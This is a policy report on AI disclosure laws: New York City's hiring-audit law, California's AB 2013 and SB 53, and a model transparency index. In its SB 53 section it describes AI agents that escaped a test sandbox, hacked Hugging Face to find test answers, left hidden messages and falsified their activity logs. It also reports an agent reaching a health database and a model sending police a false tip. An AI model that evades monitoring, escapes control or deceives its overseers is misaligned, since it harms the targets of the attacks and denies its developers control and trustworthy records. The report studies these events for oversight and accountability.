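The law requires annual inventories only through 2027. OMB's guidance has no end date, but a future administration could change it without congressional approval. Inspectors general stopped reviewing agencies' spending data when a similar statutory requirement expired in 2021.

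### New York City's hiring law

New York City has the oldest law that makes private companies publish audits of their AI. Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must have an independent auditor test the software each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates that they use the software.

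*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a study of how employers responded in the first months. The researchers recruited 155 students to act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent).

Those percentages are not compliance rates, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The law applies only if software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city defined this to mean that the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets this test. Two companies could use the same program on the same applicants, and only the one that concluded it gave the score the most weight would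 have to publish an audit.

The researchers call the result "null compliance". When an employer has posted nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it broke the law. It may have no such software, or it may have decided that the law does not apply. It may never have heard of the law, or it may still be looking for an auditor. Its lawyers may have told it to keep a bad audit private. The compliance rate is:

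*compliance rate = employers that posted an audit ÷ employers the law covers*

The study reports the rate's numerator, 18, but not its denominator, the number of employers that used covered software. The rate would be about 9 percent if half of the 391 employers used such software, 46 percent if one in ten did, and 100 percent if only the 18 did.

The audits that employers did post are also hard to interpret. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a program passes 50 percent of men and 42 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.84. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, although Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular score. The software may be fair, or employers with bad results may not have posted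 their audits.

Employers had good reason not to disclose. The city can fine them $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most $547,500 for one that continues all year. A published audit that showed bias could lead to a much more expensive discrimination case. The chance of a fine was also low, because the city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints and had no special power to investigate. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. The researchers knew of no complaints when they published their results.

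In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to a copy of the announcement on the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department handled complaints poorly and had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, a web page with no named author, reports that the department found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.

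If those figures are right, the department's lack of effort explains some of the uncertainty, since a second team reviewing the same companies found far more possible violations. The 17 cases remain unconfirmed because the comptroller faced the same unclear definition. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to improve.

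New York City's law on AI hiring tools also had a weak start, with poor enforcement, but the number of published audits has probably grown since. Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, had found only five companies with public results. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 reports, although these covered only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. The two searches used different methods, so their counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Some employers also stopped using hiring software because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). If many did, the law may have had an effect that counting audits would miss.

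The law was meant to help applicants avoid biased software, but Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the study of 391 employers, concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the notices and audits. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how these tools affect employees. The study might also show how many employers use them.

The city has a similar problem with its own AI. In September 2026 another state audit criticised it for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. As with NASA, that does not show how many tools are missing from the report.

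### The federal duty to report on large models

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI with more than 100 requirements for federal agencies. One was that the Commerce Department collect reports from companies that trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold that California later adopted. Companies had to describe how they protected the model from theft and give the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry.

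The department proposed detailed rules in September 2024, including a quarterly reporting requirement. It had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the duty after less than fifteen months.

Nobody outside government could calculate a compliance rate for this duty, because the reports were confidential and there was no public list of the models it covered. Outsiders could see only whether the duty still existed. Its end was a clear case of decay, although the duty had barely started to work. As with the law on company ownership, the executive branch ended the reporting without a vote in Congress.

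The federal AI inventories also began with an executive order, but they survived two changes of president. Trump issued the original order, and the Biden administration kept and expanded it. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in 2025, OMB kept the inventories. By then a statute required them, so the president could not cancel them alone. The inventories also cost little and caused agencies less embarrassment than companies might fear from reports on their own models, so the statute was probably not the only reason they lasted.

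### California's training-data law

AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to describe their training data, took effect in January 2026. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the largest companies' initial disclosures. OpenAI published a short document of general statements, such as that it uses public, partner and user data. Google posted a similarly brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that the data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address each item in the law.

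xAI sued instead, so far without getting the law suspended. It argued that the law would force it to give away trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech, and that competitors would gain more from the descriptions than consumers. Shen and colleagues partly agree, in that the law does not make clear what consumers could do with the information.

They argue that laws like AB 2013 rest on three fallacies, each a failure to account for a gap. A specification gap exists when a law requires information that cannot achieve its purpose. A novelist who wants to know whether a model learned from a particular book needs a tool that searches the training data for it. An auditor checking whether the data represent the whole population would need all of the data or a random sample. AB 2013 requires only a general description, which would not help either person. Lawmakers also weakened the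 bill after companies objected, replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and letting developers give the number of data points as a range.

AB 2013 requires more than anyone can make companies do. It does not name an enforcer, so cases would probably fall under California's general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in that much in a little over a second. Private citizens can sue only if the missing information cost them money, and they cannot collect penalties. A frank description of training data might help an author or a privacy regulator bring a much larger case, so a company could rationally prefer to break this law.

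Checking whether a description of training data is true is harder still. A model can learn from a document without ever repeating it, and it can produce, word for word, a passage that was not in its training data. Testing the model from outside therefore cannot settle what the company used, and someone would have to inspect the company's files.

Shen and colleagues use food labels to show what can happen when nobody checks disclosures. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a random sample of products and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two federal agencies responsible for food labels later stopped random testing, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. The checking of private companies decayed, much like the checking that ended with the inspectors general's reviews. Without the tests, nobody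 can say whether the labels became more or less accurate.

The last is the outcome gap, the gap between publishing information and changing what companies do. To close it, readers have to understand the information and have another product to choose, and companies have to care about losing them. Shen and colleagues doubt that consumers have much choice, because most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. Companies may also respond in ways lawmakers did not intend. When food companies had to declare sesame, more products began to list it, because declaring too much was less likely to get a company into trouble than declaring too little.

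These are arguments supported by examples, and the evidence on AB 2013 itself covers four companies in the law's first weeks. Shen and colleagues also judged the descriptions by whether they could guarantee protection of copyright and personal data, which is a stricter standard than the statute sets, so a vague description could still be legal. The law also covers thousands of smaller developers, whose filing record could be much worse than that of three closely watched companies.

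The outcome gap could also be smaller than they suggest. They recommend that lawmakers write disclosures for journalists, researchers and campaigners, who can interpret them for everyone else. Community groups did this with mortgage data, but lenders reported those data as numbers in a common form. AB 2013 has no standard form, but the European Union provides one, which should make its summaries easier to compare.

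AB 2013 therefore looks like a weak start, and it is too soon to find decay. Developers must post a new description before each later release, so a researcher could save the first descriptions and compare them with those for the next few models to see whether companies give fewer details under the same legal wording, which would be decay.

### An index of voluntary disclosure

Before these laws took effect, companies mostly decided for themselves what to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has measured what they disclose since October 2023. Foundation models are large models that companies adapt for many purposes. A team led by Stanford researchers scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions about how it built a model, what the model can do and how people use it, with one point for each item the developer discloses adequately. The score measures openness and doesn't show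 whether a model is safe.

| Edition | Developers | Average score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Developers submitted information themselves |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Researchers revised the questions |

At first sight the scores show quick progress and then decay, but the method changed each time. In 2024 the researchers asked developers to send reports, which they later published. On average each developer disclosed information on 16.6 questions that had not been public before. Without those answers the 2024 average would have been:

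*58 − 16.6 ≈ 41*

This is only four points above the 2023 average and about the same as the 2025 average, so most of the improvement in 2024 came from the researchers' requests. Readers still benefited, and the pattern resembles how some federal agencies posted AI inventories after the Stanford search. It also suggests that some of the openness may depend on continued requests.

The 2025 fall is harder to interpret. The researchers added questions on topics such as how companies acquire data and monitor use, and they scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Adding these companies cannot explain the whole fall, because Meta and Mistral, which were in both editions, also lost many points. But a company could publish the same information as in 2024 and score lower because of the new questions. To separate the effect of the new questions from changes in what companies disclosed, researchers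 would need to rescore the 2024 documents using the 2025 questions, or compare only the questions that stayed the same.

Every edition of the index has another limit. Shen and colleagues, who include three of the index's creators, note that its ten questions about data do not make clear what each disclosure is meant to achieve. A company that answers many easy questions can outscore one that answers the few that matter most for safety.

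The December 2025 edition came out weeks before California's laws took effect, which makes it a useful baseline. If later editions keep the same questions, researchers could compare the items the laws now require with those that remain voluntary. If disclosure rose only for the required items, that would be fairly good evidence that the laws had increased it.

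## The first year of California's frontier AI law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its first year provides the first evidence of how leading AI companies behave when a statute requires them to report on safety. One year is too short to show whether reporting will decay, but it can show whether reporting began well and whether the state acted when something went wrong.

### What developers must publish and report

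The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts fine-tuning and other later training towards its threshold of 10^26 computing operations, so a company can cross it by continuing to train an older model. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million that makes a company a large developer, so the heavier duties also apply to a small laboratory with a rich parent company.

A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which should help anyone checking later whether frameworks have become looser.

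Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release of the model it describes. The report must give seven basic facts, including the languages the model supports and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did to follow its framework. A model that a company uses only internally needs no report, because the duty begins when the company makes a model available to others.

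Large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Summaries are due every three months unless a developer chooses another "reasonable schedule" and tells the office in writing. The office has set up an online portal for these summaries and for incident reports, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The public can also report incidents there, but the office has to review only developers' reports.

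Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The public cannot obtain the incident reports or the internal-use summaries through records requests. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized annual report that covers only incidents it has reviewed.

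SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and each penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to the $1 million limit. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips a report faces no fine under that section. Employees who work on critical safety risks can go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or created a serious danger, and they can sue if the company retaliates. That protection matters most for incidents, because outsiders may never hear about them.

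### The risk tiers missing from OpenAI's reports

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made its first accusation less than six weeks after the law took effect, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour in models with high cyber risk (Fortune, 2026). Midas said that the model had reached that level and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without the safeguards. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it complied with the law.

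A broader accusation followed in September. OpenAI had published a new Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet SB 53's requirement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the company promised in it to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, help with weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI would then place the model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk, and each tier came with its own safeguards.

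OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. It published a system card for each, but none assigned a tier or had a section for any of the four categories. Midas counts these as at least three violations.

OpenAI had published safety results, but under a different document, its Preparedness Framework. Astra's cyber risk was "critical", the framework's highest level. Midas objected that this framework does not assess loss of control, the danger OpenAI had been warning about all summer. OpenAI replied that the framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

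Midas has a fairly strong case under the wording of the statute. A large developer must follow its framework, and its transparency report must summarise the results of assessments made under that framework. OpenAI either assigned the tiers and left the results out of its system cards, or did not assign them, in which case it seems to have broken its promise.

OpenAI's best defence is probably that the Preparedness assessments are the ones its governance framework calls for, and that the tiers only label the results. This could work for cyber risk, which both documents cover, but it is harder to apply to loss of control if Midas is right that the Preparedness Framework leaves it out. OpenAI has a better argument on manipulation, which probably falls outside the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. If so, the company would not have to publish those results, though it would still have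 to carry out any assessment it had promised.

The maximum fine would depend on how a court counted the violations. Three deficient reports would cost at most $3 million. If each missing category in each report counted separately, the limit would be:

*3 reports × 4 categories × $1 million = $12 million*

Midas is a campaigning organisation, and neither accusation has led to a ruling. But its main factual claim in September is easy to check against the public system cards. Fortune's reporters also found no tiers in them, and OpenAI's reply did not dispute this.

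OpenAI published a framework and three system cards, so an auditor who only counted documents would have found no problem. Midas found the gap by comparing the cards with the framework, which it could do because OpenAI had made a precise promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, told Fortune that under SB 53 "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The gap would have been much harder to find if a company had promised only to consider loss of control.

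This gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks. OpenAI could end the dispute by adding tiers to its system cards or by removing the tiers from its framework. Removing them would make later reports comply by lowering the requirements, and would be an early case of decay in the framework even if the system cards did not change.

### The Hugging Face incident and the reporting threshold

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack and had switched off their usual safety filters to measure this accurately. The models appear to have broken into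 Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part the following week.

State officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

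The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares each with what has become public about July.

| Kind of incident in SB 53 | What was present in July | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that leads to death or bodily injury | Neither element, on the public accounts | Access to the weights, and death or injury |
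| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | A cyberattack without human supervision, by models that had escaped their developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer that gets around its controls and shows a higher catastrophic risk | False entries in activity logs | Open to argument |

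Snow's answer is clearly right for the first three kinds on the known facts. Nobody has reported a death or injury, and the damage to Hugging Face was far below $1 billion by any public account.

The fourth kind is more difficult because it does not require anyone to be harmed. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". Deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" does not count, and the episode must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left hidden messages for one another and falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring.

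The law excludes tests meant to bring out deception of the developer. KQED reported that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI said its test was meant to measure hacking. A company could argue that deception is a natural part of a hacking test, but OpenAI had not asked the models to leave the test environment or hide their activity from its staff.

The dispute would then be about whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The strongest argument that it did is that the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the kinds of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic. The argument against is that the agents were looking for test answers, which is far from causing an event that kills more than 50 people. Both positions are reasonable, and no court has considered them.

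Snow spoke on 10 August, before the METR report on the falsified logs came out late that month, so he may have had less information about deception when he answered than the public had by September. In its later statement, the office repeated the general principle but did not explain how it applied the fourth category.

Legislators deliberately narrowed these categories. A California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 lists late amendments that limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". Loss of control was presumably one of them, because the final text requires death or injury. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers had weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it. Legislators wrote in the act's findings that they wanted information on emerging risks,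 but a duty to report only after somebody is hurt cannot serve as an early warning.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits, which SB 53 does not. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in showing he had been right about the earlier bill.

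A spokeswoman for Newsom defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated", but its updating procedure does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Any change to the incident threshold needs a separate initiative in the legislature.

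Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI called on the state in August to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face announced it and OpenAI chose to disclose its role and let outside researchers investigate. Under OpenAI's terms, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to judge the company's safeguards or its response. Voluntary disclosure gave the public far more detail than SB 53 would have, since a formal incident report would have been confidential, but it did not answer the questions that would matter most to a regulator.

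### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation by early September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. His office also said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Attorneys general from several states had already demanded information from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

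California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in state court in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and of misleading the public about how closely it watched them. Bonta's lawyers say OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, and had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

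The most significant new fact in the complaint is that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If most of these episodes were harmless, perhaps none met SB 53's reporting threshold, and the state would have had no right to a report on any of them. The state learned the figure only after it opened an investigation into an attack that was already public.

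Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The complaint alleges that the company answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quoted OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found. The company also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

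The complaint's title page cites California's general unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, both far older than SB 53. The older laws have practical advantages. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a fine, while a nuisance claim can lead to a court order requiring a company to change its conduct. The older laws also apply whether or not an incident meets the reporting threshold, and SB 53 states that its duties add to those under other laws.

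Parts of SB 53 could still apply to the July attack even if OpenAI had no duty to report it. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI promised more monitoring in its framework than it provided, it may have violated that framework. If it overstated its safeguards, the law's ban on misleading statements could apply. Either claim would require evidence about what happened inside the company, which Bonta says OpenAI has withheld.

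The state acted quickly compared with enforcement of other disclosure laws. Bonta sued about four months after the attack, while the FDA took more than 13 years to issue its first formal notice over missing clinical trial results. Acting quickly was easier here because the attack was famous and the company had admitted it. The Midas complaints are a better test of whether the state will enforce the reporting duties themselves. By early December, neither complaint appeared to have led to a penalty.

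### Other developers

Much of the first-year evidence concerns OpenAI, partly because it disclosed the most dramatic incident. But The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's announcement, and that none of the incidents triggered SB 53.

On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health database and an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The groups say companies were reportedly investigating thousands of such incidents. That figure cannot be compared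 with OpenAI's 80, because no law defines incidents below SB 53's threshold, so each company decides what to count.

Companies that have announced no incidents may be safer, or they may just disclose less. KQED pointed out in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI did not mean they had no incidents. The same problem appeared under New York City's hiring law, where an employer with no published audit could be breaking the law or exempt from it. Disclosing a failure also attracts subpoenas and lawsuits, while SB 53 does not require companies to report incidents below its threshold. Over several years, this could lead developers to disclose less.

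The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the best comparison across companies, though it covers their promises more than their legal filings. The institute rates nine leading companies twice a year. According to KQED, its latest report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels.

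Those pledges matter for SB 53 because a company cannot break a promise to pause that it has already deleted. The index found a decline at four companies, so OpenAI is not an isolated case, but it did not test whether anyone complied with the law. Some companies may have dropped their pledges before January 2026, and competition could explain the changes better than fear of a $1 million fine.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how fully each developer meets SB 53. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for the subject, said: "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She may have been too pessimistic about the published documents, which anyone can read. A researcher could check each company's framework for the ten required topics, and each large developer's release report for seven basic facts and four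 summaries. For a dozen companies with three releases each, that would mean:

*(12 × 10) + (12 × 3 × 11) = 516 checks*

One person could finish that in a few weeks. It would also supply the baseline that USAspending.gov lacked for years. But it would only show that a section existed, so the researcher would still have to compare each report with its framework, as Midas did. Outsiders could not count the incident reports or internal-use summaries.

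### Attempts to override state AI laws

SB 53 could also lose its force if the federal government overrode it, which is called federal preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House version would have lasted ten years. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome could also lose some broadband funding.

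An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the federal government would need an act of Congress or a court ruling to end SB 53. This gives SB 53 some protection that the federal law on company ownership lacked, because the Treasury could exempt nearly every company from that law on its own. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) discussed how California should implement it.

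A comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November, according to Barmann, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its effect on California would depend on whether the final text overrode state reporting duties or only added to them. Some of California's representatives prefer national rules, including Ro Khanna, who told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing SB 1047 and that regulation belonged at the federal level.

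SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least as strict as California's. Developers can then choose to follow the federal rules instead of the state's, and a developer that does so violates SB 53 if it breaks them.

This arrangement would spare companies from filing the same report twice. But the federal rules need not require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports while keeping its power to penalize companies that fail to file them. The arrangement covers only incident reporting, so developers would still have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports.

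### Box-ticking, or a new law under test

The argument that compliance has been box-ticking rests mainly on OpenAI's system cards. The company wrote a framework for the statute but continued to assess its models under another document, and it described the first as an explanation of how its practices fit the rules. This closely resembles the symbolic compliance Edelman found in employers' antidiscrimination policies, where a document satisfies the law while separate procedures govern the work. The weakened pledges at four companies also suggest box-ticking.

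But the published reports also worked partly as legislators intended. Fortune reported Midas's complaint about Astra 11 days after the model came out. Midas could make the complaint as an outsider because the law had turned a voluntary promise into a duty and the evidence was public. By contrast, inspectors general needed access to agencies' files to find comparable faults in federal spending data. Companies and officials also learn what a law requires during its first year, and OpenAI may have believed that results under the Preparedness Framework were enough.

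The incident reports fit neither reading well. On the official interpretation, OpenAI had no duty to report, so it apparently did not pretend to comply and the state had nothing to enforce. California's reporting threshold is so high that a year without reports could mean perfect compliance, total neglect or a year without deaths. Readers will learn little from the office's first yearly report, due from January 2027, if it records no incidents. A total above zero would be more informative, though the report will not identify the companies involved.

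On balance, the evidence suggests that SB 53's rules for published documents are still being tested, while its confidential reporting has started weakly. Readers compare the public documents with one another and complain, whereas the incident rules did not cover the year's best-known loss of control. The state responded vigorously, but it used a subpoena and older statutes, so its response is better evidence of Bonta's willingness to act than of how well SB 53 works.

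The next few releases should make it clearer whether the framework is binding. It will have proved so if OpenAI begins to publish the tiers or the attorney general obtains a penalty for their absence. If OpenAI instead removes the tiers and gives only a general justification, other developers will learn that they can meet the law by promising less.

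## Which design features kept reporting in use

New York and Illinois based their AI laws on California's SB 53, with changes to parts of the text, so some weaknesses that SB 53 showed in its first year will probably reappear there. The European Union had already chosen a different design, and a bill in the US Congress would add another. The older disclosure laws give some basis for judging these designs, but nobody tested their features one at a time. Laws with good audits often had influential users too, so it is hard to tell which kept the reports accurate.

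### Four laws and a bill

The three state laws share the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the legislature's bill unless California's text replaced it. The sponsor negotiated a compromise that kept several of the original provisions and became the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois bill passed more easily, clearing the House 110 to 0 according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

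Three members of the House introduced the federal bill, H.R. 8094, in March 2026. U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, a year to write reporting rules. It would cover any model that has dangerous capabilities, has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or was built with more than 10^26 computing operations. LegiScan's *US HB8094* (2026) lists no progress since the House sent the bill to a committee the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

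| Feature | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act | EU AI Act | H.R. 8094 (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring outside audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028, no end date | No fixed cycle, but the AI Office can test models | No |
| Government sets definitions and format | Lists the contents only | Lists the contents, and an office can add rules | Lists the contents, with some summaries machine-readable | Standard form for training data | Yes, by FTC rule |
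| Office that tracks who must report | No | Yes, with a public list of filers | Yes, with a public list of filers | AI Office, which developers must notify | FTC identifies them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Set by existing FTC law |
| Reader with a duty to act | Must review incident reports | Must review incident reports | Two offices must review them | AI Office can order changes | None specified |
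| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Same as California | Same as California | Lawyers disagree | No duty to report incidents |
| Scheduled revision | Yearly advice on who is covered | Yearly advice from 2028, plus power to make rules | Yearly advice from 2029 | Periodic reviews | FTC updates its rules yearly |
| Protection for employees | Safety staff | None in the act | Safety staff, and others under a general law | Confidential reporting tool | None |

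### Audits without an end date

Inspectors general have assessed agencies' improper payments for 13 years with almost no gaps, but they stopped testing spending data when the law no longer required it, and agencies' own certifications were a poor substitute. This record strongly supports independent audits as a way to find bad reports. It gives much less support to the idea that audits alone improve reports, since years of audits at the Department of Veterans Affairs did not prevent the Phoenix scandal.

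Illinois is the only one of the five to require outside audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. From 2028, every large developer must hire an auditor each year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

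The weak point is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act forbids either to have a financial interest in the other and bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, makes a stronger proposal, in which the government would accredit private auditors, assign them to companies and do much of the checking itself. Federal agencies are already in a similar position, because they can't choose a more lenient inspector general.

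The Illinois audit also has a gap. It covers compliance with the section of the act on frameworks and transparency reports, while the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. An auditor could check whether a company followed the incident procedures in its own framework, but the act does not clearly ask whether it reported every incident it should have. That question is where an auditor could add most, because outsiders cannot see the incidents. It would not take much work either. Suppose a company had logged 80 episodes and wrongly decided that eight of them were not reportable. An auditor who examined 30 at random would find at least one of the eight with a probability of at least:

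*1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96*

Qualified auditors may be scarce, since many of the people who can judge a frontier model's safety tests work for the companies that build such models. Ziosi and colleagues, whose Carnegie report supports SB 53's general approach, say California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Illinois has some time because its audits start in 2028, and a fixed yearly demand for them should encourage firms to train people.

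### Definitions and formats set by government

OMB's first programme inventory and New York City's hiring law both left key definitions to the organisations that had to report, and outsiders struggled to tell what was missing. Mortgage lenders reported in a common form, which helped community groups compare them. These cases are good evidence that common definitions make reports comparable, but weaker evidence that they make reporting last, because the mortgage data also had determined users.

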